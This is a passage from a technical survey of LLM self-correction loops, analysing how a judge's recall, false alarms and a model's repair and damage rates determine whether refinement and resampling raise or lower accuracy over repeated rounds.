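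Another way to protect correct answers is to keep the old answer by default. For many of the math runs, Zhang told the model to act as a verifier and reply KEEP, or CHANGE with a new answer only if it could identify a concrete error. With this rule, Olmo-3.1-32B's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 48.6%. Scoring whatever new answer could be found in the reply gave only 26.8%. Much of that difference probably comes from replies with no readable new answer, but those would also hurt a loop that automatically replaces the old answer.

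The rule can also be too cautious. OLMo-3-7B kept its answer in 1,301 of 1,319 cases and ended with the same 533 correct answers it started with, without fixing any wrong ones.

A more selective method is to write the revision first and accept it only if it seems better than the original. Suppose this comparison blocks 80% of harmful changes and accepts 80% of repairs. For the accused chemistry model at stage 3, the damage rate would fall from 32.3% to about 6.5% and the repair rate from 6.4% to 5.1%, lowering the break-even precision from 83% to 56%. If the comparison instead blocked 80% of both, the break-even precision would stay at 83% and the loop's net benefit or harm would shrink to a fifth.

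Zhang's experiments didn't test such a comparison. The closest evidence is Reitich's experiment, in which Qwen 2.5 chose between two answers and rarely rejected a correct one. Those answers came from independent attempts, but a revision written in response to false criticism may be harder to reject. If the judge that made the false criticism also compares the answers, it may repeat its mistake and prefer the revision that follows its advice.

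## Whether a correct criticism leads to a repair

Catching an error gains nothing if the revised answer is still wrong. The one-round formula multiplies recall by the repair rate (r·u), so the same proportional increase in either adds the same number of repairs. In the first example, doubling recall to 60% or doubling the repair rate to 80% would each add 4.8 repairs per 100 answers. But a higher repair rate also lowers the break-even precision, from 33% to 20% in this example, whereas a judge that catches more errors usually raises more false alarms.

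Repair rates vary widely, from about 6% when the chemistry model was told it was wrong to at least 80% when Polat and colleagues' database checker supplied reference values. Measuring how criticism affects u also requires a comparison with fresh attempts, because a second try sometimes succeeds by luck.

### Training a critic on the results of its advice

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, made successful repair the training goal. Their method, CTRL, trains a critic for programming problems while the model that writes and revises the programs stays fixed. Both start as the open 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and revision stops when the verdict is "correct".

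The training has two stages.

1. In the supervised stage, the model writes critiques with the help of hints based on unit tests, which run a program and check its output. If the program fails every test, the hint suggests starting again. If it fails only some, the hint gives the error message and the test case. The critic then learns to write the same critiques without the hints.
2. In the reinforcement stage, the critic writes several critiques of one program, and the fixed model revises the program once for each. A revision scores 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Training makes a critique more likely if its revision scored above the group's average.

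A group has no effect on training if all its revisions pass or all fail. The critic therefore learns from programs where the choice of critique can change the result. The reward depends only on the revised program, not on the verdict.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, as percentages of all programs. The trained critics saw no test results here. For comparison, the last two rows show results obtained using the tests.

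| Feedback | Passing | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained critic (self-critique) | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after the supervised stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Fully trained critic, one round | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Fully trained critic, two rounds | 14.18 | 7.27 | 0.97 |
| Fully trained critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
| Raw test output | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
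| Untrained critic that sees the test output | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

Xie and colleagues define the last two columns as shares of the initially wrong and initially correct programs, but the figures add up only as shares of all programs (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76). When converted to correction and corruption rates, they show that one round with the fully trained critic fixed about 5% of the wrong programs and broke 11% of the correct ones. The untrained critic fixed 2.5% and broke 23%.

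The two comparisons with test output show how much guidance matters once tests have reliably established whether each program works. The pass rate was 2.8 points higher when the untrained critic explained the raw output than with the raw output alone. About half of that difference came from extra repairs and half from fewer broken programs.

The trained critic also helped a stronger model. GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round, compared with 21.0% when GPT-4o criticised its own programs. But on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, GPT-4o did better with its own criticism (34.8%) than with the trained critic's (33.4%).

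### Equal F1 scores with different effects

The critic's macro F1, the average of the F1 for passing programs and the F1 for failing ones, was 68.55 after the supervised stage and 69.10 after reinforcement learning. Despite these nearly equal scores, the supervised critic's feedback broke 3.03% of all programs, while the fully trained critic's broke only 0.85%. Better advice may not explain the whole difference, because two critics with the same macro F1 can have very different false-alarm rates.

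The separate F1 scores allow a rough estimate of those rates. As printed, the fully trained critic scores 93 on passing programs and 45 on failing ones. That is impossible if fewer than 8% of the programs pass, so the column labels are probably swapped. The table shows what the scores imply with the labels switched, assuming the model revises only rejected programs.

| Critic | Recall | False-alarm rate | Repair rate | Damage rate | Precision | Break-even precision |
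|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81% | 34% | 3% | 68% | 97% | 96% |
| Supervised | 96% | 63% | 4% | 61% | 95% | 94% |
| Fully trained | 90% | 37% | 6% | 29% | 97% | 84% |

On these estimates, the supervised critic rejected nearly two thirds of the correct programs. Reinforcement learning cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of 1.7 and the damage rate by a factor of 2.1, so better verdicts and less harmful advice both contributed. Precision hardly changed because there were so few correct programs to reject. The main improvement was in the break-even precision. The damage rates are imprecise because the percentages are consistent with 165 problems run five times, which would give only about 65 correct programs in total.

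Even the fully trained critic's repair rate is only about 6%. At that rate, raising its recall from 90% to 100% would add 0.5 points to the pass rate, while doubling the repair rate would add 4.7 points. On problems this hard, finding more errors helps little until the model can fix more of them.

### Rewarding verdicts or teaching feedback

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) compared ways of training a checker for math problems. Qwen3-8B served as both solver and checker, in a loop that ended when the checker accepted an answer or after 20 rounds. They tested it on about 150 "Hard" problems, which Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time, and about 150 "Hardest" problems, which it never solved in 32 attempts.

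One checker received a reward whenever its verdict was right. Wu and Raghunathan report that this helped "only marginally" compared with an untrained checker, and they show the result in a graph without exact figures.

Their own method uses the fact that a model can find a mistake more easily when it has a correct solution for comparison. One copy of the checker receives the reference solution and comments on the attempt. A second copy learns to give the same verdicts and comments without the reference. It trains on its own outputs and also receives the reward for correct verdicts. The loop uses only the second copy.

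Final accuracy on the Hard problems was 27.4% with this checker and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the Hardest problems, accuracy with this checker was 5.5%. The gain was much larger on science questions that Qwen3-8B had never solved in the selection runs, where accuracy was 21.0% with this checker and 2.1% with the untrained one.

Other attempts to teach better feedback failed. Training the checker on a fixed set of the informed copy's comments brought no gain, possibly because it was never trained on its own outputs. Rewarding comments that GPT-5.2 rated highly had little effect. Rewarding feedback quality is therefore not enough by itself, and CTRL may have benefited from scoring the revision rather than the comment.

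Wu and Raghunathan also isolated the value of the comments by taking every verdict from the answer key. In the baseline, the solver received only the message "Your solution appears to be incorrect." Adding the untrained checker's comments raised final accuracy on the Hard problems by 5.2 points, and the trained checker's comments raised it by another 3.2. Every version had perfect recall and no false alarms, so the 8.4-point gain must have come from more successful repairs over up to 20 rounds.

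The repair rate also depends on the model that revises. In another experiment, Wu and Raghunathan kept the trained checker fixed and trained the solver inside the loop, rewarding it for a correct final answer. The solver had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. After training in the loop, it reached 27.3% on the Hardest problems, compared with 16.1% for a solver given the same amount of extra ordinary training. Some of the gain came from better first attempts, which rose from 10.7% to 14.7%, rather than from better use of feedback.

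Before it was trained inside the loop, the solver had been trained only on first attempts. At that stage, with equal computation, it did better by generating new answers than by revising. The untrained solver and the solver trained inside the loop both did better by revising. Wu and Raghunathan attribute the difference to the solver trained on first attempts never having learned to use feedback.

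### How much detail helps

In *GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), models had to produce graphs (networks of nodes and edges) that met a specification, such as a connected graph with 15 nodes and 22 edges. A program checked each graph against the specification. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini's quality score (0 to 1) changed over three rounds with different types of feedback.

| Feedback | Change in quality |
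|---|---|
| None, just try again | −0.003 |
| Pass or fail | +0.046 |
| Coarse description of the violations | about +0.054 |
| Detailed description of the violations | +0.061 |

The bare pass-or-fail signal gave about three quarters of the full gain. Part of that may come from ending the loop once a graph passes, since plain retrying can go on to change a good graph. GPT-4o-mini also had the full specification in its prompt, so it could look for the violated constraint itself. That is harder when the error is a subtle step in a long proof, which may be why comments added so much in Wu and Raghunathan's experiment.

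Neither more rounds nor more detail helped when the instructions were to imitate graphs from a particular field, such as citation networks. Quality stayed between 0.750 and 0.754 in all 24 combinations that Wei and colleagues tried. The graphs already met almost all the constraints that the program checked. They mainly lacked text resembling the reference graphs, and the program didn't check for that.

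Detail seemed to matter more in the FormalRx experiment on Lean statements. Wang and colleagues found a gain of 7 problems out of 100 with detailed feedback and 2 with a bare verdict. There were few actual repairs in either case. The model wrote eight versions of each statement, and a problem went back for revision if the checker rejected any of them, so many of the returned problems already had a correct version. In the first round, only 4 of the 100 problems gained their first correct version with detailed feedback, and none did with the bare verdict.

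On Wang and colleagues' separate test set, the corrected statements in the detailed feedback were right about 73% of the time, so the model could have succeeded by copying them. Grading the checker's corrections directly would show whether the model's revision added anything. Until someone does that, the experiment is weak evidence that explaining an error helps a model fix it.

### When exact feedback still fails

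In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met constraints a program could check, and gave them feedback that was always correct and complete. The length tasks required an exact word count and certain phrases. The lexical tasks required particular words, sometimes in particular positions. The combined tasks fixed the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence.

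After every draft, the program listed all remaining violations. For length, it told the model exactly how many words to add or delete. The models had up to eight revisions, and there were 480 cases of each type. The table shows the percentage of cases in which selected models eventually met every constraint.

| Model | Length | Lexical | Combined | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
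| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1 | 54.8 | 97.1 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

These figures include first drafts that needed no revision, so they aren't repair rates. To compare the models as revisers, Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of models the same drafts. Llama 3.1 8B was much better than the larger Qwen3 14B at acting on the same information. Starting from Qwen's drafts, Llama met the length constraints in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%. Among drafts that weren't already correct, Llama led by at least 45 percentage points in every such comparison.

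When the program asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for anything from 10 fewer words to 20 more, its median change in length was zero. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much when shortening a text and add too little when lengthening one. Most unsuccessful runs, including 85% of those on the length tasks, repeated an earlier draft word for word.

Jiang and colleagues tried to get models unstuck by deleting the earlier conversation except for the current draft and its feedback. In a set of length cases where the model was stuck, this raised the share in which Llama 3.1 8B escaped the repetition on the next revision by 42 percentage points. Its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%, because the new drafts were often still incorrect.

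Hitting an exact word count is an unusual skill, so these results are weak evidence about repairing a faulty argument. But they do show that a low repair rate isn't always caused by the checker. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 almost always succeeded on these tasks, so the problem can disappear with stronger models.

### Missed errors that look like failed repairs

*ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) tested 24 prompt-based ways of checking answers, including self-criticism, criticism by another model and checks that used tools, with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The 300 problems were split equally among software repair, questions about scientific papers, logical deduction, competition math, planning household tasks and questions about financial tables. Every method scored between 17% and 22%, compared with an average of 15% without any checking.

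These overall scores can't show whether models of this size fail to find the right answer even when told what is wrong, or whether they are rarely told. The checkers accepted between 76% and 98% of the wrong answers, which Huang calls the false-positive rate. Their recall was therefore at most 24%, and most wrong answers never received a correct criticism. With 85 wrong answers per 100, a recall of 2% would limit the gain to 1.7 points even if every repair succeeded. A recall of 24% would allow a gain of 20 points, so a gain of only 5 points at that recall would point to poor repair.

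One variant, labeled "Oracle", did no better than the others. If its verdicts came from the answer key, this result would be strong evidence of a repair problem, but the high rate of missed errors suggests that they didn't.

In a smaller test, Huang had the models pause every few steps to check their own reasoning, and they mostly failed before they could attempt a repair. Of 100 checks by Qwen, 90 were stock phrases reporting no problem. Only one of 120 runs by the two models changed its answer after a check, and it replaced one wrong answer with another.

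Having the models write Python programs for the competition math and financial questions improved results more. The average score rose to 28.0%, compared with 18.7% for the best version of Huang's system without this change. The programs calculated the answer directly, so the models didn't have to work out what was wrong with an earlier attempt. On one competition problem, Qwen's ordinary answer was 0, because it used a formula that missed some cases. Self-Refine also ended with 0. Two of three short programs went through all the cases and got the correct answer, 392.

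## How repeated rounds and the stopping rule change the trade-off

The arithmetic so far covers a single round, but most refinement loops run several. A loop can recheck every answer in each round or release an answer as soon as the judge accepts it, and this choice can change which judge is better. If the loop rechecks every answer, the precise judge from the earlier examples (30% recall, 2% false alarms) eventually beats the broad judge (80% recall, 20% false alarms). If accepted answers leave the loop, the broad judge does better unless nearly all the answers were right at the start.

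The examples below keep the repair rate u at 40% and the damage rate d at 20%. They also assume all the rates stay the same from round to round, which is doubtful.

### Checking every answer again

If a share a of the answers is correct before a round, the round repairs a share (1 − a)·r·u of all answers and spoils a share a·f·d. Accuracy stops changing when these are equal, which gives

long-run accuracy = ru/(ru + fd).

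For the judge, ru is 0.12 and fd is 0.004, so accuracy approaches 96.8%. For the broad checker, ru is 0.32 and fd is 0.04, so accuracy approaches 88.9%. Each round multiplies the gap between current and long-run accuracy by 1 − ru − fd, which is 0.876 for the judge and 0.64 for the broad checker. The broad checker therefore approaches its long-run accuracy much faster, although that accuracy is lower than the judge's.

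| Rounds, starting from 60% | Judge | Broad checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6% | 70.4% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 85.8% |
| 11 | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| 12 | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| 20 | 94.2% | 88.9% |
| Long run | 96.8% | 88.9% |

The broad checker leads through round 11, so a loop with the usual three to ten rounds would end before the judge overtakes it.

The starting accuracy doesn't affect the long-run accuracy. From 90%, accuracy still rises to 96.8% with the judge and falls to 88.9% with the broad checker. These limits are the break-even points from the one-round calculation, where each checker's precision is 33%.

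Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, using the probability that a model keeps a correct answer (1 − fd here) and the probability that it corrects a wrong one (ru). They measured both in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for Llama 3 8B, and its two probabilities stayed nearly constant. When they set its starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, its final accuracy was always about the same.

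Their experiments suit the assumption of constant rates unusually well. There was no separate judge, and in each round the model answered every question again, seeing only its latest answer. No answer left the loop, so the mix of questions never changed.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use a similar two-state model to decide when to continue. Their rule applies the one-round break-even condition at the current accuracy, so refinement continues only while another round is expected to correct more answers than it corrupts. If the rates of correction and corruption are constant and ru + fd is below 1, accuracy approaches its limit without crossing it, so the rule gives the same result in every round. The rule helps decide when to stop only if the rates change and someone keeps measuring them.

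Even at a low corruption rate, losses can add up over repeated rounds. Liu and Meng found that self-correction lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 6.2 points at a corruption rate of 2%. One round at that rate can lower the score by at most 2 points, so the loss must have built up over several rounds. A prompt telling the model to verify its answer first reduced the corruption rate to 0% and turned the loss into a gain of 0.2 points. They also tried stopping refinement adaptively, which prevented harmful rounds, but asking the model for its confidence lowered the score by 3.8 points.

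### Stopping when the checker accepts

If answers leave the loop once the judge accepts them, any error the judge misses stays in the final answer. When the judge wrongly flags a correct answer, that answer stays in the loop, so a later round may repair any damage caused by revising it.

In each round, a wrong answer passes with probability 1 − r, is repaired with probability ru, or stays wrong and goes round again. The third outcome only delays the other two, so the chance of a repair before acceptance is

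k = ru/(1 − r + ru).

This is 14.6% for the judge and 61.5% for the broad checker. By the same reasoning, the chance that a correct answer passes before any revision damages it is

s = (1 − f)/(1 − f + fd),

or 99.6% for the judge and 95.2% for the broad checker. A damaged answer still has a chance k of being repaired, after which it is in the same position as any other correct answer. If C is the probability that a currently correct answer is correct when it leaves, then C = s + (1 − s)·k·C, which gives

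C = s/(1 − (1 − s)·k), and final accuracy = C × [p + (1 − p)·k].

C is 99.7% for the judge and 98.1% for the broad checker.

| Loop | Starting accuracy | Judge | Broad checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck everything, long run | Any | 96.8% | 88.9% |
| Stop at acceptance | 60% | 65.6% | 83.0% |
| Stop at acceptance | 90% | 91.1% | 94.3% |

With the judge, accuracy rises from 60% to 64.6% in the first round and barely changes after that, because the judge accepts 28 of the 40 wrong answers on the first check and later rounds don't revise accepted answers. At these rates, the judge does better than the broad checker only if the starting accuracy is above about 97%.

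One round with the broad checker lowers accuracy from 90% to 89.6%, but a second raises it to 91.6%. In the first round, the checker flags 18 correct and 8 wrong answers per 100, a precision of 31%. After revision, 17.6 of these 26 answers are correct and 8.4 are wrong. The second round checks only these answers. Because only 68% of them are correct, the checker's precision rises to 66%. Someone who tested only one round would conclude that the checker was harmful.

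A high damage rate would change this result. With d at 80% and a starting accuracy of 90%, the broad checker would finish at 89.3% and the judge at 90.2%. With a starting accuracy of 60%, the broad checker would still finish higher, at 79% compared with 65% for the judge.

Stopping at acceptance also takes few checks. Starting from 60%, the broad checker needs an average of 1.9 checks per answer. In the rechecking loop, the judge needs 12 per answer to match the broad checker.

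### Resampling and its ceiling

If the system resamples instead of revising, and all problems are equally hard, its final accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are correct:

p(1 − f)/[p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

From a starting accuracy of 60%, this gives 67.7% with the judge and 85.7% with the broad checker. Resampling is mathematically the same as stopping at acceptance with u = p and d = 1 − p, because a new answer is correct with probability p whatever the old one was. Whether to revise or resample therefore depends on how the model's repair and damage rates compare with p and 1 − p. With the broad checker, revision does better than resampling only when starting accuracy is below about 47%.

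Resampling cannot raise accuracy above the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts. Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit in 2024, using models that are now old. They used the ordinary unit tests of two programming benchmarks as the checker, and larger test sets to identify accepted programs that were wrong. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests. Many of these models would have been less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was with one.

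They also found that accepted programs were wrong more often as the number of allowed attempts grew, even though each attempt was independent. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the broad checker judges a model that is right 95% of the time on half the problems and 25% of the time on the other half, an average of 60%. Of the answers it accepts on the first attempt, 85.7% are correct. If the system keeps trying until every problem has an accepted answer, accuracy is 98.7% on the easy half and 57.1% on the hard half, or 77.9% overall. The formula that assumes all problems are equally hard would overestimate overall accuracy by almost 8 points.

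This matters most when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty of 4. For the four Llama models they plotted, the best limit was at most five attempts, even if computation was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

Newer models still have trouble recognising their own correct answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each of 86 AIME problems. At least one was correct for 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one for only 41.9%. Choosing among finished solutions differs from accepting or rejecting them one at a time, but mistakes in either task limit how much extra attempts help.

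### What happens to the rates in later rounds

The best evidence on changing error rates comes from Thought-ICS, a loop tested by Samanta and colleagues. The model writes one reasoning step at a time and, if it finds a faulty step, restarts from just before the first one. The loop ends when the model accepts its answer, finds no faulty step, or reaches the round limit.

As the rounds went on, recall rose and specificity fell. On the first check, the models flagged 55% of wrong answers (recall) and accepted 89% of correct ones (specificity). Across the checks from all rounds, recall was 75.7% and specificity was 74.9%. Overall checking accuracy stayed between 70% and 87%, so it did not reflect this change.

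The loop still raised accuracy overall, correcting 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and breaking 3.9% of the initially correct ones. If those rates held at other starting accuracies, the loop would lower accuracy for a model that started above about 73%.

The models may still be judging as well as before. Samanta and colleagues measured recall and specificity only on answers still in the loop, and an answer stays in the loop only if the model has just flagged its previous version as wrong. Correct answers that the model tends to reject therefore count again in the next round, after those it readily accepts have left.

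An example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge gives an answer the same verdict every time it sees it. It flags 6 of the correct answers and 22 of the 40 wrong ones. Each round of revision fixes 40% of the flagged wrong answers and makes no correct answer wrong. The judge flags one in ten of the fixed answers, and it keeps flagging the wrong answers it has caught until they are fixed.

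| Round | Correct answers checked | Specificity | Wrong answers checked | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 90% | 40 | 55% |
| 2 | 14.8 | 54% | 13.2 | 100% |
| 3 | 12.2 | 39% | 7.9 | 100% |

Specificity falls by more than half even though the judge never changes. If its verdicts were instead independent from round to round, both rates would stay at their first-round values.

Selection may not explain the whole collapse. The problems left in later rounds are probably harder, and judges raise more false alarms on hard problems. The mix of models in the combined figures also changes, and the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, which raises many false alarms, probably contributes many of the later checks. Checking every answer in every round, including those already accepted, would show whether the judge itself gets worse.

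The judge is much more likely to flag a correct answer still in the loop at round five than one at round one. A forecast based on first-round rates would therefore underestimate false alarms in later rounds.

### Repairs also get harder

The repair rate can also change. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026), GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had up to ten attempts to repair failing programs. The first attempt brought 53% of the total improvement, measured by the share of tests passed. Many programs still failed after ten attempts, and in between 38% and 49% of those cases the model produced the same wrong program every time. If every failing program had the same constant chance of repair, the 53% figure would imply a repair rate of about 53% per attempt, and almost no program would still fail after ten.

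Recovery differed mostly between tasks. A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if another of the model's first attempts at the same task had passed. Early rounds fix the problems that the model can solve anyway, leaving the rest for later rounds. Showing the model its full history of attempts didn't help overall, and on the hardest benchmark it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 percentage points.

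An uncorrected mistake can also carry over into the next round. Samanta and colleagues studied this in a version of Thought-ICS where the verdicts came from the answer key. Their reference for the first faulty step was the consensus of three Claude models. When the text kept for the next attempt contained no error, the new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as when it still contained one. This comparison may overstate the benefit of finding the error, because problems with an obvious mistake may also be easier to solve.

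For example, on a problem about the distance between two parallel lines, Qwen 2.5 32B projected a vector in the wrong direction in step 3 but marked step 4 as wrong. It kept step 3 and produced another wrong answer. In the next round it marked step 3 as wrong, switched to the standard formula for the distance from a point to a line, and found the correct answer, 7.

Comments from the check can make up for a poor restart, at least with a strong model. On AIME problems, GPT-OSS-120B improved from 32% to 59% when the verdicts came from the answer key and the model received no comments. When it judged itself and carried its comments forward, it improved from 28% to 83%. Better error detection can't explain this difference, since verdicts from the answer key are always correct. The model probably solved many of the problems while checking them. Across all benchmarks, it wrote an average of about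 10,200 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem during verification and only about 300 during correction.

Reitich tested directly whether rates from separate steps can be combined. Mistral answered a problem, answered again after seeing Llama 3.2's solution, and then Qwen 2.5 replaced any answer it judged wrong. The two-state model assumes that the result of each step depends only on whether the current answer is correct. When Reitich used one set of rates for all problems, the prediction was 12.1 points too high for pairs of linear equations and 10.7 points too high for the hardest arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points.

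### Blind spots and the judge's long-run lead

The judge's long-run accuracy of 96.8% depends on having a new chance in each round to catch the errors it missed. If it misses an error because the model holds a false belief, asking again may produce the same verdict. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) argues mathematically that if all the checks share the same blind spots, repeated self-criticism adds no independent evidence, and growing confidence in the answer may only reflect those blind spots.

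If the judge misses the same 28 errors in every round, refinement can repair at most 12 of the original 40, so accuracy can't go above 72%. For the broad checker, which misses 8, the limit is 92%.

False alarms lower both figures. In the extreme case, each checker flags the same questions in every round, whether or not the current answer is correct. Those questions are revised every round, and in the long run u/(u + d), or two thirds, of them have correct answers. The judge flags 13.2 questions per 100 and leaves 58.8 correct answers alone, so its long-run accuracy is 58.8 + 8.8 = 67.6%. The broad checker flags 44 and leaves 48 correct answers alone, so its long-run accuracy is 48 + 29.3 = 77.3%. The judge therefore goes from leading by 8 points to trailing by about 10.

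A real judge's repeated verdicts on the same answer fall somewhere between fixed and independent. Running the judge twice on unchanged answers would show how many of the errors it missed the first time it catches the second time. If it catches few, extra rounds won't give a precise judge high recall.

Blind spots matter less when the loop stops at the first acceptance, because an answer with a missed error is returned without another check. Consistent verdicts can even help, since the checker will keep flagging a caught error until the model fixes it. But a correct answer that the checker always rejects will stay in the loop until the round limit. Requiring several passes before acceptance gives the checker more chances to catch an error, but this helps little if it misses the same error each time.

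### A loop with a solver and a model as judge

*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) describes a loop that combines a reliable check with an unreliable one. The model translates a problem into answer set programming, a language for stating rules and exceptions, and a solver searches for solutions that satisfy the program. The model then either accepts the solver's output or rewrites the program. The loop stops when the model accepts the output or reaches the revision limit.

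The table shows average accuracy for five models. Mystery Blocksworld is the block-stacking task with disguised vocabulary, and SudokuBench contains Sudoku puzzles with unusual extra rules.

| Benchmark | Model answers directly | First program | After revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles, very large | 65.3% | 49.8% | 88.5% |
| Zebra puzzles, custom set up to 12×12 | 24.2% | 38.0% | 71.3% |
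| SudokuBench | 8.4% | 31.6% | 59.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 64.2% | 44.0% | 72.6% |

On two of the four benchmarks, the first program did worse than a direct answer, and the revisions more than made up the difference.

Most of the repairs involved errors that the solver reported. Across the two sets of Zebra puzzles and SudokuBench, 360 of the four reasoning models' first programs failed to compile, but only 18 did after revisions. When a program ran but gave a wrong solution, the model had to detect the error itself. The number of these programs rose slightly, from 117 to 127, partly because fixing the syntax exposed other mistakes.

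Another 104 programs still had no solution at the end, down from 116 before revision. These failures were easy to detect, since a puzzle should have a solution, but the solver's output gave almost no clue about which rule was wrong. Ishay and Lee suggest adding tools that identify the conflicting rules.

They also report a "false-accept rate", the share of accepted outputs that were wrong, which differs from 1 − r, the share of errors that the judge missed. In the first example of a judge, 28 of the 86.8 accepted answers are wrong, so the false-accept rate is 32%, although the judge misses 70% of the errors. The table covers 1,000 problems, which include both the puzzles and tests of reasoning with exceptions.

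| Model | First program correct | Correct after revisions | Accepted outputs that were wrong | Problems with no accepted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 93.9% | 5.1% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1% | 86.9% | 8.8% | 18 |
| o4-mini | 36.6% | 82.3% | 12.4% | 42 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 81.9% | 13.9% | 62 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.5% | 45.0% | 37.3% | 333 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 50 wrong outputs and failed to accept any output for only 11 problems. Raising the revision limit could therefore help with at most those 11 problems, because the loop had already ended for the 50 wrong outputs. DeepSeek V3 might benefit more from extra rounds, since it accepted no output for a third of the problems. But it had already used an average of 5.4 revisions per problem, and more than a third of the outputs it accepted were wrong.

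Revision didn't help everywhere. On one test of reasoning with exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 97.5% for its first programs and 93.8% after revisions. Some of that difference may come from variation between runs, but false alarms would also lower accuracy when a model has few errors left to fix.

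## Combining checkers to gain recall without losing precision

A judge that catches few errors in one reading may catch more if the loop runs it several times and flags the answer whenever any run objects. If the runs are independent, an error escapes only when every run misses it, so k runs give

recall = 1 − (1 − r)^k and false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

For the precise judge from the earlier examples (30% recall, 2% false alarms), five runs would raise recall to 83% and the false-alarm rate to 10%. Both figures are better than the broad checker's 80% recall and 20% false-alarm rate. The table gives the change in accuracy after one round, again with a repair rate of 40% and a damage rate of 20%.

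| Rule | Recall | False alarms | Change from 60% | Change from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 30% | 2% | +4.6 | +0.8 |
| Any of five independent runs | 83% | 10% | +12.2 | +1.6 |
| Majority of five independent runs | 16% | 0.01% | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Any of five runs, with blind spots | 40% | 10% | +5.2 | −0.1 |

Majority voting makes this judge worse at finding errors, because an error that each run catches 30% of the time rarely gets at least three of five votes.

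Each extra run finds fewer new errors, while the number of new false alarms hardly falls. At a starting accuracy of 60%, 91% of the first run's flags are correct, but this falls to 72% for the new flags from the fifth run and just under 33% for those from the tenth. The break-even precision is 33%, so the tenth run falls just short and the best number of runs is nine. At a starting accuracy of 90%, the best number is four.

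Runs of the same model aren't fully independent, because they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the judge has a 75% chance of catching each of 40% of the errors and no chance of catching the rest. Its recall in one run is still 30%, but five runs reach only 40%, as in the last row. Whenever some errors are harder to catch than others, recall over repeated runs stays below the formula's value. False alarms can also repeat, and if the judge keeps objecting to the same few correct answers, extra runs add few new false alarms. Repetition works worst when the judge misses the same errors each time but its false alarms are random.

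### Checking a proof in smaller and smaller pieces

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) tested three ways of applying the any-flag rule to proofs. The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof. The vertical version has the model check a few lines at a time, with the full proof in view. The progressive version checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter. It stops checking a proof as soon as one check finds an error, so only proofs that pass the coarser checks get the finer ones.

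GPT-5-mini checked 300 solutions to olympiad problems. Only solutions with full marks counted as correct. A single check had a recall of about 68% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. Progressive checking with three levels (at most seven checks) raised recall to 84% and the false-alarm rate to 14%. If half the solutions were correct, about 72% of the extra flags would be right.

Progressive checking also used a fifth as many tokens as twelve checks of the whole proof. On balanced F1, the harmonic mean of recall and specificity, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.87 for the twelve checks and 0.78 for the single check. With the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive checking scored 0.79, twelve checks 0.77 and one check 0.52. Majority voting had almost no effect.

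Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed proofs that the benchmark labels as correct but the progressive checks rejected, and sorted the objections by hand.

| Checking model | Critical error | Minor flaw | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
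| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

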